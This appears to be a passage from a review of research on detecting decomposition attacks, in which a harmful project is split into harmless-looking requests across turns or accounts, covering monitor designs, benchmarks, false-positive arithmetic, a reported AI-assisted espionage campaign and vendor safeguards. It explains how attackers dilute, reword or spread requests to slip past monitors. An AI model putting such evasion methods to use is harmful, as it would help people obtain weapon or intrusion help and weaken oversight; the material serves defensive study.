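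Chen and colleagues found that sequential monitors still worked well on cheap models, and that mixing unrelated harmless requests into a task made the task harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues tested both findings with their own transcripts. They ran all nine prompts on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. The simplest prompt caught 94% of harmful conversations. The four prompts with worked examples had no usable threshold, because they gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations.

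Mixing in harmless requests had a small effect in this benchmark. Pramod and colleagues gave each gap between harmful requests a 50% chance of containing a harmless one, and the share of harmful conversations that the monitors caught fell by one to five percentage points. In Chen and colleagues' more thorough version of the attack, every second request is harmless.

### The cost of rereading

A monitor that judges each message alone reads a conversation once. A monitor that rereads everything after each new message reads the first message $N$ times in a conversation of $N$ messages. If every message has $\ell$ tokens, the totals are

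$$\text{single reading: } N\ell \qquad\qquad \text{rereading: } \ell\,(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}\,\ell$$

In a 30-message conversation, about the average length of the harmful conversations in the Oxford benchmark, rereading everything after each new message takes 15.5 times as much input as reading each message once. The ratio rises with length, so this kind of monitor takes the most extra input on the long projects that most need it. Running the monitor only when the assistant replies reduces the number of readings.

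A small model can offset much of this cost. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, a sequential monitor based on a two-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 88% of harmful conversations at the 10% limit, compared with 97% for one based on a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

### Reading the answer before the user does

The same questions can be dangerous or safe depending on how the model answers them. If the model has given only general advice, the attacker still lacks what the project needs, but a monitor that reads only the questions can't detect this. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TurnGate, a monitor that reads the whole conversation and the model's next answer, then either passes or blocks that answer before the user sees it.

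TurnGate is meant to block at the first turn at which the user would have enough information to carry out the harmful goal $g$:

$$t_{\text{close}} = \min\{\,t : \text{Suff}(h_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde{r}_t;\, g) = 1\,\}$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, $q_t$ is the new question and $\tilde{r}_t$ is the answer not yet delivered. Suff equals 1 if these together would be enough for a capable person to carry out the harmful project. Blocking before the first turn where Suff equals 1 interrupts a conversation that might have stayed harmless, while blocking after that turn is useless because the user already has the information. In real use, TurnGate does not know $g$ and has to infer the danger from the conversation.

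To train their monitor, Shen and colleagues generated 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. In half of them, an automated attacker reached a harmful goal through harmless-looking questions, and a language model identified the turn at which the attacker succeeded. The other half used similar vocabulary for innocent purposes. The researchers first trained a four-billion-parameter model to reproduce the correct decision at each turn. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded blocks at the right turn and penalised early blocks, missed attacks and false alarms.

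| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful ones missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 83.1% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Untrained monitor that reads answers, GPT-5.2 | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
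| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

(The sequential monitors are Shen and colleagues' own runs of Chen and colleagues' method.)

TurnGate did much better than the rest, probably more because of its training than because it reads the answers. The untrained GPT-5.2 monitor also reads them but missed 79% of the attacks. A trained monitor also does worse on subjects outside its training. A version trained on chemistry missed 12% of the chemistry attacks and blocked 3% of the harmless chemistry conversations, while a version trained only on cybersecurity missed 41% and blocked 26%.

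Shen and colleagues also let the automated attacker go back and try another route when TurnGate blocked it. The attacker reached 26% of its goals in one round of five attempts and nearly 68% in five rounds. The other defences did worse, but an attacker who can keep trying will usually get through TurnGate as well.

### When a long record makes everything look suspicious

More history does not always help a monitor. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models records of an agent making bank transfers and asked them to rate its behaviour from 1 (innocent) to 5 (suspicious). The harmful records differed from the harmless ones only in that they contained a violation. When the records were short, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the harmful ones clearly higher scores on average. When the records were longer than 50,000 tokens, most of this difference disappeared because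 the harmless ones also got high scores.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues split the work between two models. One reads the full record and lists the relevant facts in neutral language, and the other judges only that list, which they call a ledger. With Sonnet 4.5, this restored a difference of more than 1.5 points on most kinds of violation in the longest records.

Neutral wording sometimes removed what made a pattern suspicious. For example, when an agent had split one forbidden payment into several small ones, the second model did not always flag them. The researchers also wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, so the ledger works best when the monitor's designer already knows which violations to look for. The study is only indirect evidence about users who ask for help with a harmful project, because its agents misbehaved on their own and the researchers lengthened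 the records artificially.

### The harm window

These monitors need a definition of when to raise an alarm. *SpecGuard* (2026), which reviews TurnGate and several similar systems, argues that none of them states in an explicit, machine-checkable form what counts as a violation over several turns. Pramod and colleagues propose a definition for agents, based on what the agent does rather than what the user asks, and use it to score monitors on labelled transcripts.

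Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and invented the results of its tools, so no real system was involved. (Nearly half of the transcripts concern prompt injection rather than misuse by the user.) Each harmful transcript has up to three labels:

- **$E$** is the first message in which the agent commits to any action that is harmful in itself.
- **$O$** is the message in which it commits to the user's final harmful goal.
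- **$O_{\text{exec}}$** is the first use of a tool from that point on, which carries out the goal.

The harm window is everything from $E$ to $O_{\text{exec}}$.

In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, a user tries to steal a company's financial data by giving the agent one small job at a time, with unrelated harmless jobs in between. At message 14 the agent drafts an email meant to trick employees into giving up their passwords. A draft harms nobody yet, so the window for a timely flag opens only at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects passwords from the replies and logs in as an employee. At message 67 it announces that it will send the stolen data to the user's address, and at message 68 it does so. A monitor's first flag is timely only if it comes between messages 25 and 68, inclusive.

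This window is 44 messages long, while the median for such tasks is 10. The monitor gives each message it judges a suspicion score, and $t^*(\theta)$ is the first message whose score reaches the threshold $\theta$. If no score does, $t^*(\theta)$ is infinite. The aim is to choose a monitor $M$ and a threshold that solve

$$\max_{M,\,\theta}\; P\big(t^*(\theta) \in [E, O_{\text{exec}}] \,\big|\, \text{harmful}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(t^*(\theta) < \infty \,\big|\, \text{harmless}\big) \le \alpha$$

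In words, the monitor should place its first flag inside the window as often as possible while flagging no more than a share $\alpha$ of harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 10%.

### Good detection, poor timing

They tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were language models given a prompt and three were based on ready-made safety filters. A common measure of overall detection is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here, a conversation's score is the highest score of any of its messages, so the AUC does not reflect when the alarm came.

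| Monitor, run on Gemma 4 | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's latest message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Rereads everything, judges the intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Rereads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
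| Extracts quotations, then judges only those | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |
| Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt | 0.94 | 94% | 14% | 3% |

The figures in the fourth column are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best timing on the test conversations. For the last column, they chose a threshold on a separate tenth of the harmless conversations. The monitor that extracts quotations, which has much the same two-step design as the ledger, had the best timing on Gemma. On another model, Qwen3.6, it did slightly worse than a monitor that judged the agent's latest action directly.

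Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. With thresholds fixed beforehand, no monitor shown in the detailed results was late on more than 3% of harmful conversations. The monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it, which counts as a failure because the window for a timely flag opens with the agent's message. When the researchers counted only scores on the agent's messages, its share of timely flags rose from 17% to 41% at the best threshold.

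They also examined 21 of the remaining early flags. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, which means the label had placed the start of the window too late. Only one was plainly unjustified. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model chose the start of each window and a second model chose the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts.

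So the poor timing scores overstate the problem for a company trying to stop malicious users. Stopping the data thief at the draft would have been better than waiting for him to collect passwords. But an early flag does harm when an honest user's conversation starts the same way, such as when a security trainer asks for a sample deceptive email. The limit on false positives accounts for this harm only to the extent that the benchmark's harmless conversations include such users.

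Pramod and colleagues also cut harmful conversations short and added a refusal by the agent. When the refusal came just before the agent's first harmful act, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most models. The monitor that judged intent flagged 82% to 99% on nine of the ten models, and it usually gave the refusal itself a very high score. The researchers count these flags as false positives because no harm was going to happen. A provider looking for dangerous customers might disagree, because the user had been working towards a crime.

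### How much the good scores depend on the test

The AUC of 0.95 warrants more caution than the timing scores, because a monitor that read only the agent's latest message reached 0.90. Such a monitor could not have done much better than guessing if every step had looked harmless on its own. Many steps in the benchmark evidently look harmful by themselves, so the benchmark tests the ability to connect harmless pieces less than its design suggests.

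TurnGate's test was much harder. At a false-positive rate of about 10%, Chen and colleagues' method on a four-billion-parameter model caught only 17% of the attacks in that test. On the Oxford benchmark, a different sequential prompt on a newer model of the same size caught 94% at the same rate. Differences between the models and prompts probably explain only part of this gap. For TurnGate's test, Shen and colleagues used attacks that had already succeeded against a leading commercial model, and harmless conversations that resembled them. Pramod and colleagues warn that good results on their Oxford benchmark are not evidence that a monitor is robust to an attacker who is trying to evade it.

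### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Even if a monitor performed as well in practice as on the benchmark, most of its alarms would be false, because harmful projects are rare. Suppose ten conversations in a million are harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It would flag nine or ten harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones.

If $p$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

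$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.95}{0.00001 \times 0.95 + 0.99999 \times 0.10} \approx 0.0095\%$$

Only about one flag in 10,500 is correct. At five minutes per conversation, human reviewers would need over 8,000 hours to find the nine or ten harmful conversations. The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare harmful conversations are.

| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged per million | Correct flags |
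|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1 in 54 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

(All rows assume 95% detection, although a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer attacks.)

Anthropic reported a rate of 0.05% for its second-generation filters on real traffic, so rates far below 10% are possible for a filter with a narrow subject. The prompted monitors in the Oxford benchmark could not reach such rates just by raising the threshold. If 5% of harmless conversations receive the highest possible score, no threshold can bring the false-positive rate below 5% without switching the monitor off. Pramod and colleagues tried a false-positive limit of 2% with their three main monitors on Gemma. For five of the six combinations of monitor and attack, including the prompt-injection tests, no threshold met the limit.

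A provider can still use such a monitor as the first stage of a cascade. If the second stage kept 95% of the harmful conversations and only 1% of the harmless ones, about nine harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations would remain, which a small team could read. But this estimate assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. A chemist's long conversation about toxic compounds could easily trigger both, and the second stage would then remove far fewer than 99% of the false alarms.

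## Finding one project across many conversations and accounts

An attacker who asks each question in a new conversation or from a new account evades a monitor that follows one conversation at a time. To catch the attacker, a provider has to detect the project, meaning all the requests whose answers go to the same person or group. The provider can't observe this directly, so it has to infer it from what the requests have in common.

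| What requests may share | How one attacker's requests can look unrelated | How unrelated people can look like one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An account | The attacker opens several | Colleagues share a login |
| A payment method | The attacker pays in different ways | An employer pays for its whole staff |
| A network address | The attacker uses several networks | Thousands of students share a university's address |
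| Timing | The attacker works slowly | Many people ask during the same hours |
| Similar content | The parts of a project concern different subjects | A class works on the same assignment |

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* explains that an attack can get through if the provider splits its requests into several groups, and that harmless requests from unrelated people can look harmful if the provider puts them in the same group.

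### Test questions that make an attacker need the strong model

A test of such monitoring needs tasks that an attacker would have reason to split up. In their 2025 paper on covert misuse, Brown and colleagues found that older test sets had few such tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a common jailbreak test, so an attacker could do those without using a model with safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker could ask those directly instead of splitting them up.

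A useful test question must therefore be too hard for a weak model, and a strong model must refuse it. The strong model must also be able to answer it without safeguards. Otherwise, an attacker's failure wouldn't show that the defence works. Brown and colleagues made such questions in four steps.

1. GPT-4.1 rewrites WMDP questions into harder and more dangerous ones on the same topics.
2. Several strong helpful-only models answer each new question, and the researchers keep it only if all of them agree.
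3. They keep the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses.
4. They put the remaining questions to Qwen2.5-7B and another open model, Mixtral-8x22B, and keep those that the pair gets wrong in at least four runs out of five.

About 1% of the candidate questions survived, leaving the fifty biology questions on which decomposition beat jailbreaks against GPT-5. A smaller set of 15 questions covers cybersecurity. The biology questions seem to measure ability in biology. Across ten models that seldom refuse, scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general performance on biology tests, compared with 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions. But the benchmark uses agreement between models instead of a checked answer key, so a mistake shared by all the strong models would count as correct.

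Whether a question is too hard for a weak model also depends on which model the attacker has. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the biology questions both by itself and with GPT-5's answers to sub-questions. Llama-3.1-405B rose from 34% to 71% with the same help, but it had refused many of the questions when asked directly. An attacker can cheaply train refusals out of an open model, so part of that gain is not uplift from GPT-5.

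### A suspicion record for each user

To test detection, Brown and colleagues split both the refused questions and ordinary WMDP questions into harmless-looking pieces. A detector then had to tell which pieces came from a refused question. Llama Guard 3 did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised the AUC to 0.76 for the pieces and 0.89 for jailbreaks, so the pieces were still harder to recognise.

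A monitor that reads a user's last thirty or so requests works if many of them are harmful, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out of view by sending harmless ones in between. Brown and colleagues instead kept a record of up to thirty of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model judge the user as a whole from that record. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

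These scores are too low for automatic bans. When Brown and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of harmful users, between 81% and 87% of the flagged users were harmless. A provider could still use such a record to choose whom to investigate.

The record is also tied to the account, so an attacker who opens a new one starts with a clean history. Brown and colleagues point out, though, that this takes effort and money, and that frequent switching may look unusual. Some real offenders seem to spread their work out. OpenAI closed dozens of accounts over the fraud with fake job applicants, and suggested in its report that understanding the whole scheme would require information from several parties.

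### Grouping requests from different accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown and colleagues first built an attack that splits a task among many agents, each of which has a small job and doesn't know the goal. A weaker model supervises the agents. Alone, the supervisor solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises, but with agents based on GPT-5.2 it solved 37% to 40%. An ordinary monitor, which reads one agent's context at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

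Their defence looks for requests that resemble each other across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system keeps earlier requests in clusters and compares the new embedding $e$ with the centre $c_j$ of each of the $M$ clusters:

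$$j^\star = \arg\max_{1 \le j \le M} \langle e, c_j \rangle$$

The product $\langle e, c_j \rangle$ is larger the more alike the two lists are, so $j^\star$ is the cluster closest in meaning. If that cluster is not similar enough, the request starts a new cluster. If a million earlier requests form 2,000 clusters, comparing a new request with every cluster takes 2,000 comparisons, while comparing it with every earlier request would take a million.

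The service stores the most suspicious entries in each cluster, without duplicates. A language model reviews a new request together with these entries if the request looks very suspicious but not quite enough to refuse, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set limit. In an invented example, the service refuses single requests at 0.8 and the limit for the five highest scores is 1.8. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.4, would pass separately, but their scores add up to 2.0 and trigger a review. The reviewing model then allows or refuses the new request.

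Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among recordings of programming agents and web use. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
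| 100 | One context at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a looser setting with the larger background, the new monitor caught 85% of attacks and refused something in 4.3% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse something in 9.0% of harmless conversations to catch as many attacks. The new monitor's slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68% of attacks. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because so few reached the reviewing model.

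The gain is real but modest, and the test was easier than a live service would be. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor did much better with the smaller background of harmless traffic. Attacks are probably far rarer in real traffic than in the test, so most of the conversations the monitor refused would be harmless, as with the monitors in the previous section. The test also treated all the cybersecurity exercises as forbidden, while its harmless traffic was mostly ordinary programming. A real service also has users who are security professionals, and their work closely resembles an attack.

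Six red teamers, who could see the monitor's scores and clusters, then spent two months attacking successive versions of it using 1,159 user identities. They found that different wording could scatter an attack over neighbouring clusters and delay the review, so Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to consider several related clusters at once. Ambiguous requests that stayed in memory too long caused false alarms, so the final version stores only the most suspicious entries.

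The exercise also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt even after switching accounts. This is encouraging for defending against universal jailbreaks, because each reuse gives the monitor another example.

The false-positive rate does not measure all the harm to honest users. The monitor may refuse a person's request partly because of what strangers asked, and the reviewing model reads parts of other people's conversations to decide. The person affected would find it hard to dispute evidence from somebody else's account.

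### Searching anonymous traffic

The requests that make up a harmful project may have little in common on the surface. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to recognise their shared purpose from a single stream of all requests, without any information about who sent them.

TwinGate uses two small language models, each of which turns a request into a list of numbers. One is an ordinary model that represents what the request literally means. Sun and colleagues trained the other to give similar lists to requests that serve the same harmful goal, even if they concern different subjects. For a harmful request $i$, training reduces the following loss:

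$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j \ne i} e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the list for request $i$, $P(i)$ is the set of other requests in the batch that serve the same goal, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The loss falls when $z_i$ moves closer to the lists for requests in $P(i)$ and further from all the others. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes harmful requests away from them but never pulls harmless requests together. When Sun and colleagues trained a version that also grouped harmless requests, its performance collapsed.

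In use, TwinGate first checks whether a new request means almost the same as an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier decision, which keeps common harmless questions from triggering alarms. Otherwise, it uses the specially trained model to compare the request's purpose with those of earlier requests, and blocks the request if any is close enough. Because this check needs an earlier request to match, the first piece of an attack always gets an answer.

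Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate on 3.62 million requests, with more than 8,600 harmful goals. The goals in the test were different from those in training. In a test with one attack per goal, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of about 77% of the attacks, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at the 2.65th request. Requiring three matching earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, reduced the share of attacks caught to 51%.

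In a live test, an automated attacker reached 99% of its goals without TwinGate and 9% with it. The attacker's failed attempts stayed in TwinGate's memory, which made later attempts easier to recognise. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded at most 18% of the time, even with full knowledge of the monitor.

These results are much better than those of the monitor that groups accounts, but the tests are hardly comparable. Sun and colleagues took some of their harmful goals from HarmBench, and those goals would fail the requirement that a weak model can't do the task. Their harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, so few are likely to have asked for the same help as the attacks. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* recommends including harmless requests that do ask for the same help, because without them a monitor that blocks a whole topic can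 appear to have identified the attacker.

TwinGate is fast, handling more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors, but it needs a lot of memory to track projects that take weeks. One 40-gigabyte processor stored about six million earlier requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second. When there was room for only a quarter of the requests, merging similar records kept detection nearly as good. If this also held at a much larger scale, two weeks of traffic at that rate would fill about fifty such processors for each of TwinGate's two databases.

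A large company could afford to keep such records, but Sun and colleagues warn that keeping them indefinitely would conflict with users' privacy. Deleting them sooner protects honest users but helps an attacker who is willing to wait.

### The price of knowing who is asking

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which Sun published with other colleagues in August 2026, finds that when the provider cannot link identities, such monitoring cannot be both strong against attackers and a small burden on honest users. The remedies it names give the provider more evidence about who is asking, or limit what people can do with the answers. It acknowledges that these remedies have drawbacks, including for privacy and access.

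A per-user record would be useful again if providers could reliably link accounts to the people using them. A provider could check an official document before opening an account, as banks do, and Brown and colleagues suggest that banks' existing checks could help establish who is behind a payment. The provider would then be able to link a person's name to everything they have asked, which for many people includes questions about their health, marriage or legal trouble. A data breach or court order could expose all of it. Some people have no suitable documents, and others, such as dissidents and journalists' sources, have good reasons not to show them. A determined criminal can still borrow or buy a verified account.

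A credential that protects privacy would reduce some of the drawbacks of identity checks. For instance, an independent body could check a person's documents and issue a digital token that proves the holder has only one account, without giving the provider a name. The provider could still link the person's requests. But this needs a body to issue the tokens, and it would still exclude people without documents.

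Charging for new identities is simpler. Suppose a monitor can recognise a harmful project only after ten requests from one account. An attacker who needs fifty answers must then open at least six accounts, so a deposit of $20 costs the attacker $120 and an honest newcomer $20. A group that is already paying for laboratory equipment would hardly notice. A deposit of $500 might deter more attackers, but it would also exclude most students and many people in poor countries. Payment also tends to reveal who somebody is, so even a small charge has some privacy cost. (A later section estimates how much time a ban costs an attacker.)

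Authorisation for sensitive uses puts the burden on fewer people. Most users never need detailed help with dangerous pathogens or with breaking into computers, so a provider can block such requests by default and unblock them for people whose employer vouches for them. Everybody else keeps their privacy. The approved users have to disclose where they work and perhaps what they are working on, which a company may regard as a trade secret. Established laboratories can arrange this more easily than independent researchers, students or small firms. An approved person can also misuse the access, or lose the account to a thief. (The next section describes the access programmes that providers now run.)

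The provider can also control how people use the answers. It might run an agent's code only inside its own closed environment, restrict the agent's tools, or delay the release of a result. This suits software work, where the provider can observe what the code does. However, customers have to let the provider see their data and results, and they can't run the code elsewhere. This helps little against chemical or biological projects, because someone who has read an explanation can act on it anywhere.

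No one knows precisely how large these drawbacks are. Authorisation looks most proportionate for weapons-related questions, since few people need detailed answers to them. It works less well for common questions, which are the ones an attacker would choose when splitting up a project.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known real case of linking such activity comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for work from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal.

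In a post with the same title as the report, Anthropic wrote that it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and uncovered the campaign in a later investigation. Brown and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. So the company found a project rather than a single bad conversation, but apparently only after something had prompted its investigators to look. Brown and colleagues also note in their 2025 paper that Anthropic does not specify how the group distributed its work across identities. This case therefore can't show whether an automatic monitor would have connected the activity sooner.

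The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic responded by banning the accounts, notifying the affected organisations and sharing its findings with government agencies and other companies. Anthropic also added classifiers for this kind of abuse and began to develop tools for earlier detection. The bans ended the group's access through those accounts but could not undo any intrusion that had already succeeded.

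Outside experts disagreed sharply about the report when it came out in November 2025. CyberScoop found that some thought it confirmed existing fears about AI-assisted hacking, while others thought it was misleading. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some researchers called the account "made up" or said Anthropic had overstated the incident.

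The most concrete complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that, without these, other organisations can't check whether the same group attacked them too. Outsiders also have little to verify. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont publicly made much the same complaint, and added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already possible with existing tools. He may well be right, but a provider would have to detect the activity either way.

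The attackers' identity is less certain than Anthropic's wording suggests. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but a security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that Anthropic had given no hint of its evidence. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks, more cautiously describes the group as likely connected to China.

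Researchers also questioned Anthropic's estimate that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Such a percentage depends on how one counts the work, since choosing a target may take a person a minute but matter more than thousands of automated steps. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in later cases. AI directly executed or coordinated most of the operations in that report, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

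## What Anthropic and OpenAI run in their products

Anthropic and OpenAI each described their safeguards in detail when they first released a model that they thought might help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. OpenAI's was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code for the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) sets out how the company tested and protected it. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.)

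Both companies called the new safeguards a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic was still testing whether Opus 4 needed the protections and wrote that it might return to the older ones.

Anthropic has since become more certain of the danger. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts that model at the same level. Anthropic places all of them below CB-2, the level at which a model could help develop novel weapons.

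### The attacker that both companies plan for

OpenAI describes the threat much as Anthropic does. It expects that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, so it made universal jailbreaks its main concern. It planned for novices and for experts who want to make a known biological weapon.

OpenAI worked with outside specialists to list dozens of tactics that an attacker might use in pursuing a weapon, and marked some steps as critical. A step is critical if the project requires it, many kinds of attacker would face it, and AI would play a central part in it. The N-step calculation, by contrast, counts every step equally. If safeguards reliably withhold help with one step that the attacker can't complete any other way, their performance on the other steps matters little.

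Specialists from SecureBio who tested the agent noticed that it could handle more of a project at once than earlier models, so they could combine background, experimental design and practical help in a single request. The number of requests in a project was thus already falling in 2025, and much of the defence depends on that number.

Other experts tried a version without safeguards and found that it still gave wrong details. These errors could set back even a semi-experienced attacker by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

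### From refusal training to the real-time filters

OpenAI sorts sensitive biological content into three categories. "Weaponization" is help that hardly anyone needs for a legitimate purpose, such as evading the checks on orders of genetic material. "High-risk dual use" is practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a biological agent that can reproduce. Vaccine researchers may need this help too. "Low-risk dual use" is general scientific explanation.

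OpenAI trained the agent to refuse weaponization requests and to answer dual-use questions without actionable detail. The trained agent gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time on difficult prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and 96.9% of the time on a harder-than-usual selection of prompts resembling real traffic.

Two automated checks examine the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answer. A fast classifier detects whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the answer to a category and determines whether the user may see it.

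| Check | Share of relevant content caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Is this about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Is this dangerous biology? (difficult examples) | 83.8% | 64.7% |

A wrong flag from the reasoning model blocks a harmless answer, and in this test more than a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI accepted these errors to catch more of the dangerous content.

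These figures allow a rough estimate of how much gets through all three layers. If their failures were independent, a difficult prompt would succeed with probability

$$0.121 \times (1 - 0.960 \times 0.838) \approx 0.024$$

An attacker who needed fifty answers would then have to make about 2,100 attempts, which gives OpenAI many chances to notice. But the three figures come from different tests, and a disguise that fools the model may well fool the monitor too. Someone with a universal jailbreak would need few attempts beyond the fifty.

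Both generations of Anthropic's filters check for harm from the start, while OpenAI's first classifier checks only the subject. Making a biology question sound innocent should therefore be less effective against OpenAI's system, because innocent biology questions go to the second, slower model anyway. However, attackers have a reason to disguise biology as another subject. OpenAI's approach also sends every biologist's ordinary questions to the slower model, whereas Anthropic's probe escalates only about one exchange in twenty.

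For its most capable public models, Anthropic also now sends some blocked requests to a less capable model. When the classifiers stop a biology request to Fable 5.2, for example, the older Opus 5 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An honest student still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality. An attacker is limited to the older model, which is still likely to help with the easier parts of a project.

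### Harmless pieces and a one-hour quiz

OpenAI recognises that a user might collect information gradually or combine harmless answers from several sessions. It considers this risk low because of an experiment with novices who had scientific training outside biology. They took two one-hour quizzes on making biological agents, one using ordinary web resources and the other using those resources plus the protected AI agent.

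On one quiz, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, which would be fairly large, and the results were reasonable evidence that it was smaller.

A moderate effect remains possible, and the experiment provides little evidence about decomposition. Participants had an hour and at least one day's practice with the agent, while OpenAI's own attacker has weeks or months to learn which questions work. Brown and colleagues got much more out of a well-guarded model by using software to split up the questions, but the novices in this experiment were not asked to split up theirs.

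### Slower review and account bans

Both companies can examine a conversation again after the answer has been sent, without making the user wait. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. These are more accurate than the real-time filters, and Anthropic uses them to estimate how often the filters miss something and how often they block harmless requests.

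OpenAI's card gives more weight to action against accounts. Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, search for and ban users who are trying to make a weapon. OpenAI also tries to recognise people who return under a new account, and may notify the police in extreme cases. The card does not mention warnings before a ban.

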